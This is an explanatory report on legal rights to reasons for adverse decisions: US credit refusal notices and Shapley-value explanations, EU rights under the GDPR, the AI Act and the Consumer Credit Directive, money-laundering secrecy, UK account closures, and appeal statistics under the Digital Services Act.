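A lender using a traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. A low score on a factor doesn't necessarily make it a reason for refusal, since some factors earn few points for any applicant. To identify the reasons, the lender has to compare the applicant's points on each factor with some baseline.

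The official commentary describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other uses the average for all applicants.

A hypothetical applicant scores 90 points for payment history, 40 for utilisation (the share of available credit in use) and 30 for length of credit history. The total is 160, below the pass mark of 210.

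| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 90 | 110 | 20 | 120 | **30** |
| Utilisation | 40 | 65 | **25** | 60 | 20 |
| Length of history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 160 | 215 | 55 | 215 | 55 |

The applicant's biggest weakness is utilisation when compared with people who only just passed, but payment history when compared with everyone who applied. The commentary allows either answer, even though the applicant, the scorecard and the decision are the same. It also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison, but does not define the phrase.

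With only three factors, a lender could list them all and the choice of baseline would hardly matter. But when a scorecard has 15 factors and the letter has room for four, the baseline determines which ones the applicant hears about. Section 1002.9 does not require the lender to disclose its baseline. Form C-3 lists the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants", which could describe either group.

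Comparing the applicant with people near the pass mark shows roughly what was enough to get approved, so it is closer to advice. Comparing them with the average of all applicants shows what was unusual about them. Under either method, fixing the listed problems may not reverse the decision. If this applicant raised both payment history and utilisation to the near-pass averages, they would have 205 points, and the lender would refuse them again.

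Other baselines can give results that differ more from those of the commentary's methods. Suppose the maximum points are 150 for payment history, 70 for utilisation and 100 for length of history. The applicant fell short of these by 60, 30 and 70 points, so length of history becomes the top reason. Both of the commentary's methods rank it last, so a lender that listed it alone would struggle to argue that its result was substantially similar.

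### Models whose points do not add up

In a scorecard, each factor contributes its own points regardless of the others. In many machine-learning models, a factor's effect depends on the other factors. A missed payment might lower the predicted score much more for someone whose credit cards are near their limits than for someone who rarely borrows, so the missed payment has no fixed number of points.

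A common way to divide up the result is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share the gains from cooperation among players in a game. In a credit model the features take the place of the players. The method starts from a baseline, replaces its features one at a time with the applicant's, and records how much the score moves at each step. Because the movement depends on the order, the method averages over every possible order. For feature *i* out of *n* features, the formula is:

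*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The last bracket is the change in score from adding feature *i* to *S*, and the fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The results for all the features add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

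Suppose a model gives these scores, with a pass mark of 190:

| | Low utilisation | High utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 215 | 205 |
| Missed payment | 195 | 155 |

An applicant with a missed payment and high credit utilisation scores 155, while a baseline applicant with neither problem scores 215. Starting from the baseline, adding the missed payment first lowers the score by 20 points, and adding high utilisation then lowers it by 40. In the reverse order, high utilisation lowers it by 10 and the missed payment by 50. On average, the missed payment accounts for 35 of the 60 lost points and high utilisation for 25, so both look like principal reasons.

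The baseline could instead be an approved applicant who has high utilisation but no missed payment and scores 205. Utilisation then has a Shapley value of zero, because it is the same for both applicants, and the missed payment accounts for all 50 lost points. A letter based on this calculation would leave out utilisation, even though lowering utilisation alone would have raised the applicant's score to 195, which is a pass. Both calculations are correct, but each measures the difference from a chosen baseline, and with this baseline the result omits a factor that the applicant might have been able to change.

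The baseline is usually a sample of many people, with the results averaged over them. On an ordinary scorecard, this reproduces the arithmetic in the official commentary exactly. The earlier applicant's Shapley values are −20, −25 and −10 when the baseline is near-pass applicants, and −30, −20 and −5 when it is all applicants. Shapley values are therefore a natural extension of the older methods, though the commentary doesn't mention them, and they are equally sensitive to the comparison group.

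With 20 features, calculating Shapley values exactly means evaluating more than a million combinations, so software often estimates the values. Mixing one person's features with another's can create impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's scores for them may be meaningless. A lender with hundreds of features must also group them into phrases that fit in a letter. Any of these steps can produce a reason that doesn't match what the model did. The Regulation B commentary requires reasons to accurately describe the factors scored, so a lender would be wise to check them, for example by changing a named feature and seeing whether the score changes.

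### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give "the specific and accurate reasons for adverse actions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). A lender could not defend a vague notice by arguing that nobody understood the model.

Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023 and dealt with the sample forms. The CFPB (2023) was concerned about models that use data from outside the usual credit file, some of which comes from consumer surveillance and has no intuitive link to repayment. The checklist in Form C-1 has no entries for such data. The law firm Cooley gives an example in *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023). If a model penalises someone for where they shop, "purchasing history" would be too vague a reason,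 and the lender would need to add details such as the type of establishment, its location or the goods bought.

Another law firm, Skadden (2024), objected that this was a higher standard than the CFPB's own forms set. A sample letter can tell an applicant that their history of making payments on time "was not satisfactory" without identifying any payment. Skadden is right about the inconsistency, but most people know what a late payment is and can look for one in their credit report, whereas someone who reads "purchasing history" may not realize that a particular shop counted against them. The regulation's ban on ticking the nearest reason supports part of the circular, but it doesn't establish how much detail a truthful reason needs.

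Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency argued that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. It also said that it was cutting back enforcement and that nobody had good grounds for relying on non-binding documents. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the agency does not intend to prioritise enforcing the guidance while reviewing it.

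The duty to give reasons did not depend on the circulars. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, advises lawyers that the statutes, regulations and official commentary are unchanged, and that a court can still adopt a circular's reasoning if it finds it persuasive. The notice doesn't criticise either circular on credit decisions. The NCLC (2025) slightly overstates this when it says the notice contains no criticism of specific interpretations, since a footnote criticises a 2023 opinion about bank fees.

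A lender that uses a complex model must still give specific, accurate reasons and can't just pick the closest one from a checklist. It has less official guidance on how this applies to unusual data, and less reason to expect the CFPB to investigate. State authorities and other federal regulators share some of the CFPB's enforcement powers, and applicants can sue under the ECOA themselves.

### The 2026 rule and what notices can help prove

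On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule, effective 21 July, that narrowed Regulation B's protections against discrimination. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises three changes. The agency removed the "effects test" and declared that there is no liability for disparate impact under the ECOA. It narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements of intent to discriminate. It also restricted special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for groups that have had trouble getting credit.

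The Government Accountability Office, which reviews new federal rules for Congress, lists the same three subjects in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). None of them concerns the duty to notify, so refused applicants are owed the same notice, with the same deadlines, as before. The rule does change how useful a notice may be as evidence of discrimination.

A policy has a *disparate impact* when it looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group. According to the NCLC, Regulation B had referred to an effects test for such policies since 1977. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, and this excludes 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants. The refusal letters would list "length of residence". One letter would not show anything about race, but a set of them would help a lawyer identify the policy to challenge.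 With statistics on the policy's effects, the lawyer could have pressed the lender to show a legitimate business need for it, even if nobody had meant to discriminate.

Under the CFPB's new reading of the ECOA, the same letters and statistics would not establish a violation. The applicants would need evidence that the lender treated people differently because of race. Notices can still help with that if the stated reason turns out to be false or the lender applied it unevenly. For example, a lender might refuse a Black applicant for "length of residence" after 18 months at an address and approve a white applicant with similar finances after 12. The refused applicant's letter would show only the reason for their own refusal, and getting the approved applicant's records from the lender usually takes a lawsuit or a regulator.

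In a separate rule of 1 May 2026, the CFPB also removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders would have to report on small business loans, so outsiders will not get a large data set in which to look for patterns in those reasons. Litigation and repeated delays had already held up the reporting programme, and KPMG (2026) concludes that the new rule makes little practical difference to lenders' current obligations.

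Disparate-impact claims remain possible under other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, but a lenders' association has asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. Federal enforcement is shrinking more widely, and the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

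Courts may reject the CFPB's reading. In May, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations challenged the April rule in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced another suit, filed on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises businesses, also considers it unclear whether judges will agree with the agency (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). Lenders that discard their records of who was refused and why may regret it if the effects test returns.

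## Legal texts: European rights to an explanation, and duties to withhold one

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. The main right to an explanation in the European Union applies only to automated decisions, but it isn't limited to credit and can also cover a rejected job application or phone contract. A bank that suspects money laundering, however, may have a duty to withhold its reasons, and may commit an offence if it tells the customer too much.

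### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. A filter that blocks one question to a chatbot would rarely have such a serious effect.

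Companies can still automate these decisions when a contract makes it necessary, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) lets people find out what they would be contesting. On request, a company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, along with its significance and likely consequences, normally within a month. Companies must also describe their automated decisions in general terms when they collect the data, but the GDPR doesn't require them to give reasons when they refuse someone, so people have to know that they can ask.

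For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding on its own. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the disagreement.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, began when a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA led a lender to refuse credit to a person identified as OQ. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, OQ asked the agency to explain the logic of the score and to erase data. SCHUFA supplied the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision.

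The CJEU disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's final step had counted as a decision, the applicant could have been left without an explanation. The agency would have owed none because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have given one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

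The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties in Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. In the United States, only the lender has to explain.

The CJEU did not set a threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score clearly relies on it, but this is much less certain if its staff approve 40 of those 100 after looking at other evidence. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the ruling also left open how much information the applicant could get.

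### What a company must explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed that question. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit. It added only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her.

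An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. Another Austrian court then asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to hand over scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

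The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced. Even if the model is complicated, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. A bare formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

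An explanation such as "You would have got the contract with two fewer changes of address in the past three years" is much easier for a refused customer to use than a formula such as "Your score was 620 − 14*a* + 0.8*b* − 37*cd*". To use the formula, she would need to know what each letter stood for, which values the agency had used and what the pass mark was. She would then have to do some algebra to find out what had lowered her score most.

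That sentence is a counterfactual explanation, and the CJEU accepted that a court could find this kind of explanation sufficiently clear. The CJEU wrote in its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the method "could in particular be appropriate", so companies are not obliged to use it. A counterfactual may miss the main reason for the refusal, as Barocas and colleagues warned. An American notice has the opposite weakness, since it need not show the applicant how much would have to change.

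Unlike a simple explanation, a formula lets an expert check the result. The Austrian court wanted such a check because the agency's favourable account of CK's credit contradicted the phone company's refusal. Under the CJEU's ruling, CK can use the general right of access to check her data and obtain the credit profile that the phone company actually received. The agency must then explain any difference between that profile and the score it gave her. These rights could expose a false explanation, but CK had to spend years in court over a €10 contract to establish them.

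### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law rules out such a blanket exception. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the comparison scores the Austrian expert wanted.

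This procedure prevents a company from ending the discussion by calling its model secret, and it allows somebody to check the model without making it public. The drawback is that an authority or court has to get involved, and few people would pursue that over a phone contract. Many explanations should not need the procedure, though. Telling a customer that two fewer changes of address would have been enough for approval reveals little about the rest of the model.

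### A proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the amendments Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. It also criticised provisions that would let companies refuse some access requests or charge for them. These provisions could matter as much as Article 22, because people get their explanations by making access requests.

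By March, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the rewrite of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed on its negotiating position in October, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, and the existing articles apply in the meantime.

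### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer, meaning the business or public body that used the AI system, to explain a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

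Article 86 covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems used in recruitment, education, public benefits, law enforcement and migration. It also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). However, the entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so Article 86 probably would not help a customer whose bank transfer was stopped by a fraud check.

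The main advantage of Article 86 of the AI Act over the GDPR is that the right to an explanation can still apply when a human makes the final decision. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) gives the example of public bodies that use an algorithm to select people for officials to investigate for fraud. Article 22 of the GDPR would often not apply in such cases. Article 86 can also cover decisions that use no personal data.

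The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR comes first for most fully automated decisions. AlgoSoc also worries about exemptions for systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks. A business could avoid explaining a system by arguing that it only did preparatory work for a human decision. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center's manual for an Austrian ministry, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), points out that Article 86 contains no detailed instructions on how to comply.

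It is unclear whether people can use the right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date for the right to an explanation as 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general application date. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't postpone Article 86.

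One reading is that the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies, because lawmakers chose which chapters to delay and did not include this one, and because the article refers directly to the list in Annex III. The other reading is that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so no explanation is owed yet. A lender would be prudent to prepare for requests now, but a refused applicant can't rely on getting an answer before December 2027.

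Some applicants may have to wait longer, because the European Parliament and Council also kept a rule that exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender that introduced a scoring model in 2025 and never significantly changed its design might owe no explanation under Article 86 in 2028. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

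### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) is more practical for consumer loans. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including many of the small, interest-free and buy-now-pay-later loans that the previous directive left out.

Article 18 gives applicants the right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The processing need not be the sole basis for the decision, so applicants don't have to prove how heavily the lender relied on a score. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

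If the lender rejects the application, it must tell the applicant without delay. Where it used automated processing, it must also mention the right to a human assessment and explain how to contest the result. The rejection itself need not contain the principal reasons, but the applicant gets a right to human review that US credit law doesn't provide. How useful the review is depends on what the reviewer checks. Comparing the applicant's payslips with the recorded income may reveal a mistake that simply running the model again would repeat.

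### When a bank may not explain

Banks must watch for money laundering and report their suspicions to the authorities. An explanation that alerted a suspect could give them time to move the money or destroy evidence.

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank and its staff to tell anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has filed a suspicious activity report. Federal regulations extend the ban to any information that would reveal whether a report exists. The ban does not cover the underlying facts, so a lender that rejects a loan application because of a forged payslip can truthfully write "unable to verify income" without mentioning a report. But no general federal law requires a bank to explain why it closed a current account, so a cautious bank has good reason to say nothing.

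In the United Kingdom, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes *tipping off* a criminal offence. Bank employees can go to prison for revealing that someone has made a report, or that an investigation is under way, if this is likely to harm the investigation. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed. The agency has seven working days to respond. If it refuses, the bank must normally hold the payment for up to another 31 days, and a court can extend this period. The customer may get no explanation throughout this time.

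In *Shah v HSBC*, a customer claimed more than $300 million in losses after the bank delayed several of his payments and would not explain why. The High Court ruled for the bank in 2012. It held that the contract implicitly allowed the bank to withhold information when disclosing it might amount to tipping off.

Most blocked payments have more ordinary causes, and for these the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 require an explanation. A bank that refuses a payment must notify the customer, usually by the end of the next business day. It must give its reasons if possible and explain how to correct any factual error that led to the refusal. Since October 2024, banks have also been allowed to hold a payment for up to four business days if they suspect that somebody is defrauding the customer. They must then tell the customer why and what information they need. In the earlier blocked-transfer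 example, a UK bank should therefore ask for the missing confirmation instead of replying "Transfer not completed". Neither duty applies if notifying the customer would be unlawful.

With an exception of this kind, silence can itself be a clue. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts and has filed reports on 100 of the customers. If it explains the other 900 closures, anyone who gets no explanation can infer that they were reported. If it also withholds reasons from 500 of the 900, only one in six of the customers without an explanation was reported. This protects the investigations better, but 500 people lose an explanation that the law allowed them to have.

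### The UK's 2026 rules on account closures

New UK rules took effect on 28 April 2026 after complaints that banks were closing accounts without adequate reasons. A bank or other payment provider that ends an open-ended contract must generally give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months. In the notice, the provider must explain the decision in a detailed and specific enough way for the customer to understand it. The provider must also include how to complain, including to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The rules cover only contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, so people with older accounts may not benefit.

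The rules resolve the conflict in favour of secrecy. A bank doesn't have to explain a closure if doing so would be unlawful, for example because it would amount to tipping off. It can also give less notice in some cases of suspected serious crime. A bank's silence can still be revealing, and the rules arguably make it more so, since a customer who knows that banks normally have to explain closures may draw conclusions when theirs doesn't.

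A customer who gets no reason can still complain to the ombudsman, which can accept evidence from the bank in confidence. As with trade secrets under the GDPR, an independent body can then review the decision even though the customer is not allowed to know the reasons for it. The customer may win compensation if the bank acted unfairly, but can hardly correct a mistake in evidence they haven't seen.

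### Reasons for doctors

A US health rule requires explanations for professionals as well as patients. Since January 2026, the rule, from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, has required many health plans to give the doctor or hospital a specific reason whenever they deny *prior authorisation*, which is a plan's approval of a treatment before it agrees to pay. The rule covers private Medicare plans, Medicaid and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, but not prescription drugs or most employer plans. Covered plans other than marketplace plans must decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days.

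The duty applies whether a person or a program denied the request. Patients have separate rights to a written notice and an appeal, but the doctor can often do more with the reason. Suppose a plan refuses to pay for a scan because it has no record that the patient tried physiotherapy. The patient may not know that such a record matters, while the doctor can find it and send it the same day. If the plan considers the scan medically unnecessary, the doctor can dispute that or choose another test. From January 2027, plans must also make the reason available electronically to doctors' systems and patients' apps.

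### How the duties differ

| Rule | Who receives the reason | How specific it must be | When it arrives | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit notice | Applicant | Principal reasons | Within 30 days of a completed application, or on later request | Correct errors, reapply, sue |
| GDPR | Person subject to the decision | The logic actually applied and the result, in clear terms | Normally within a month of a request | Contest the decision, usually with human intervention |
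| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | The AI system's role and the decision's main elements | On request, with no fixed deadline | Use it to challenge the decision under other laws |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Loan applicant | The assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision | On request, after prompt notice of rejection | Give their view and get a review |
| UK payment refusal | Customer | Reasons if possible, and how to fix factual errors | Usually by the next business day | Correct the error and try again |
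| UK account closure | Customer | Enough detail to understand the closure | Generally 90 days before closure | Complain, or move to another bank |
| Money-laundering secrecy | Authorities, not the customer | No reason that would reveal a report | May never arrive | Complain without knowing the evidence |
| US prior authorisation | Doctor or hospital, with a separate notice to the patient | Specific reason for the denial | With the decision, often within seven days | Send evidence, appeal or change treatment |

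The rules on payments and medical treatment provide the fastest explanations, and in these cases the recipient can often fix the problem by supplying whatever is missing. Explanations under the broader European rights are slower and must be requested, so they suit a dispute about a credit score better than a payment due that afternoon. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove a user's content to send the user a statement of reasons without a request.

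## Official records: notices and appeals on online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers social networks, online marketplaces and other services that host what users post. A user who loses a post or an account gets a statement of reasons and can appeal to the platform or to an independent body, usually for free. Platforms must also publish figures on these decisions and appeals. The records now cover hundreds of millions of decisions, but it is hard to tell from them how often platforms are wrong.

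### From a removed post to an outside review

Much of this began as a voluntary standard. Digital rights groups and academics published the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 and expanded them in 2021. Under the principles, platforms were to tell users which rule a post had broken, how the platform had detected it and how to appeal. They were also to let users add information to an appeal and have it reviewed by someone who hadn't made the original decision. Platforms could endorse the principles without following them.

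The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) made similar requirements binding. Under Article 17, a platform owes the user a statement of reasons if it restricts a post, a payment or an account because it considers something the user posted illegal or against its terms. Demoting a post so that fewer people see it also counts. The statement must include:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, which countries it covers and how long it lasts
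- the facts the platform relied on, including, where relevant, whether somebody had reported the post
- any use of automation to find the post or make the decision
- the law or contract term the platform relied on, and why the post breaks it
- how the user can contest the decision.

The platform must send this statement by the date the restriction begins, unless it has no contact details for the user or the content is deceptive bulk advertising. The statement must be "clear and easily comprehensible and as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the DSA contains no benchmark for this, so platforms largely decide how specific to be.

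Suppose a marketplace removes a listing for a kitchen knife and tells the seller only that the listing broke its terms. The seller may think the problem was the price, the photograph or the description. If the marketplace instead cites its rule against weapons and explains that a classifier identified the product as a combat knife, the seller can reply with the manufacturer's product page.

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the post was neither illegal nor against its terms. Either way, it must send the user a reasoned decision. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means". A platform may therefore let software remove a post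 on its own, but a person must be involved in deciding the appeal. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. Small companies are exempt from the rules on appeals but must still send a statement of reasons.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, without complaining to the platform first. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine such bodies in eight countries. The platform pays for the procedure, which should normally take no more than 90 days. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body's decision isn't binding, so a user who wins may still have to go to court.

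### How often appeals succeed

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives the largest totals. In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

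The *reversal rate*, the share of appealed decisions that are overturned, varies widely between platforms. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms disclosed the outcomes of 45.3 million complaints and reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39% of them. YouTube reversed 10%, TikTok 46% and the clothing marketplace SHEIN 94%. Google Search recorded 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

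These differences need not mean that some platforms are more careless than others. If a marketplace removes a toy because its safety certificate is missing, and restores it when the seller sends the certificate, it has reversed a decision that was correct at the time. A marketplace with many such cases could have a very high reversal rate while making few mistakes.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

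Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". But it covers only the decisions that somebody appealed, which may be very different from the rest.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts. Users appeal 3% of the removals, or 30,000, and the platform reverses 30% of those, which gives 9,000 known errors. Nobody has looked again at the other 970,000 removals, so the total number of errors depends on a figure that the platform doesn't publish:

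| | If 2% of unappealed removals were wrong | If 30% of unappealed removals were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reversed on appeal | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors nobody appealed | 19,400 | 291,000 |
| Total errors | 28,400 | 300,000 |
| Share of all removals | 2.8% | 30% |

The platform would report the same 30% reversal rate in both cases. The lower total is plausible if most people appeal only when they have a good case and spammers accept being caught. The total would be higher if many people don't understand the notice, expect to lose or don't care enough about an old joke to appeal. Dividing the 9,000 known errors by all 1,000,000 removals gives 0.9%, which would be the correct error rate only if every unappealed removal was correct.

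Both totals also depend on the platform having decided every appeal correctly. If it wrongly rejected 10% of the other 21,000 appeals, there would be another 2,100 errors.

Comparing reversal rates can be misleading, as another set of figures shows. The largest platforms must now publish the precision of their automated moderation, the share of flagged items that broke the rules. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists a precision of 98% for TikTok and 86% for YouTube's moderation of users' posts. By this measure, a post that YouTube's systems flag is nearly six times as likely to be a false positive as one that TikTok's flag, yet TikTok's reversal rate is almost five times as high as YouTube's.

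The precision figures are not reliable either, because each platform assessed its own accuracy. YouTube also reported that the same moderation caught only 0.15% of violations, while its systems for advertisements caught almost all of them, so it is doubtful that the two figures measure the same thing. Independent reviewers could produce a more trustworthy error rate by checking a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone had appealed them.

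### Disputes the outside body could not review

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the certified outside bodies. It started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its moderation decisions, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). From April 2025 to March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made more than 10,200 decisions, according to its *Transparency Report*.

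The centre saw the disputed content in only 2,907 of these decisions. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Its results for posts were:

| Platform | Removed posts reviewed | Removal overturned | Left-up posts reviewed | Decision to leave up overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 341 | 55% | 599 | 55% |
| Instagram | 167 | 47% | 770 | 71% |
| TikTok | 83 | 49% | 564 | 63% |
| YouTube | Not given | Not given | 227 | 53% |

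Somebody wanted more than two-thirds of the posts in this table removed, so a total that mixes the two kinds of dispute is a poor guide to how often platforms wrongly silence people. Campaign groups also submitted many of the hate speech complaints, often choosing posts that illustrated a wider problem, so these complaints were far from a random sample.

In another 7,378 decisions, the platform didn't supply the content and the centre ruled for the user by default. These decisions penalise the platform for not taking part and contain no finding that it was wrong. If defaults count as wins, users won 88% of all decisions, compared with 59% of those in which the centre could examine the content. Maynard reports that 85.5% of outside disputes decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform, and suggests that the cases that reach this stage may be stronger. Default decisions may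 explain much of the 85.5%.

The problem is clearest with account suspensions. The centre began accepting disputes about them in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by March 2026. Just over 5,000 fell within its scope, which excludes subjects such as hacked accounts and impersonation. For these, it asked the platform for the last post that allegedly broke the rules, but it received the content in time to decide fewer than 150 cases on their merits. It overturned the suspension in about 35% of the cases it decided this way.

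Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, although the user had supplied all the details the platforms had agreed were needed. Others sent only the user's profile text, or incorrectly argued that Article 21 didn't cover suspensions for repeated violations. Meta provided content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Part of the difficulty may be technical, since Eder and colleagues report that some platforms struggle to trace their own decisions and assemble an account's history. But a platform that can't find the post behind a suspension can hardly give the user an accurate reason for it.

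When the centre receives the content, it can decide the case on its merits. A Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech, and TikTok sent the centre the post. The centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended restoring it and removing the strike against the account. TikTok did both. A user who wins by default gets no such finding, and the platform has nothing to learn from the decision.

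Winning a dispute also doesn't guarantee a remedy. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work at the German dispute body User Rights, report that TikTok handled content as the body recommended in nearly 90% of cases and Meta in about 13%. These figures include cases where the body agreed with the platform. Users got what they wanted from Meta in less than 7% of cases.

User Rights also shows the complainant's explanation to the platform before ruling and invites it to reconsider. Platforms then corrected their decisions in 36% of completed cases. The rate was above half at one platform and about 2% at another.

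### What the public database contains

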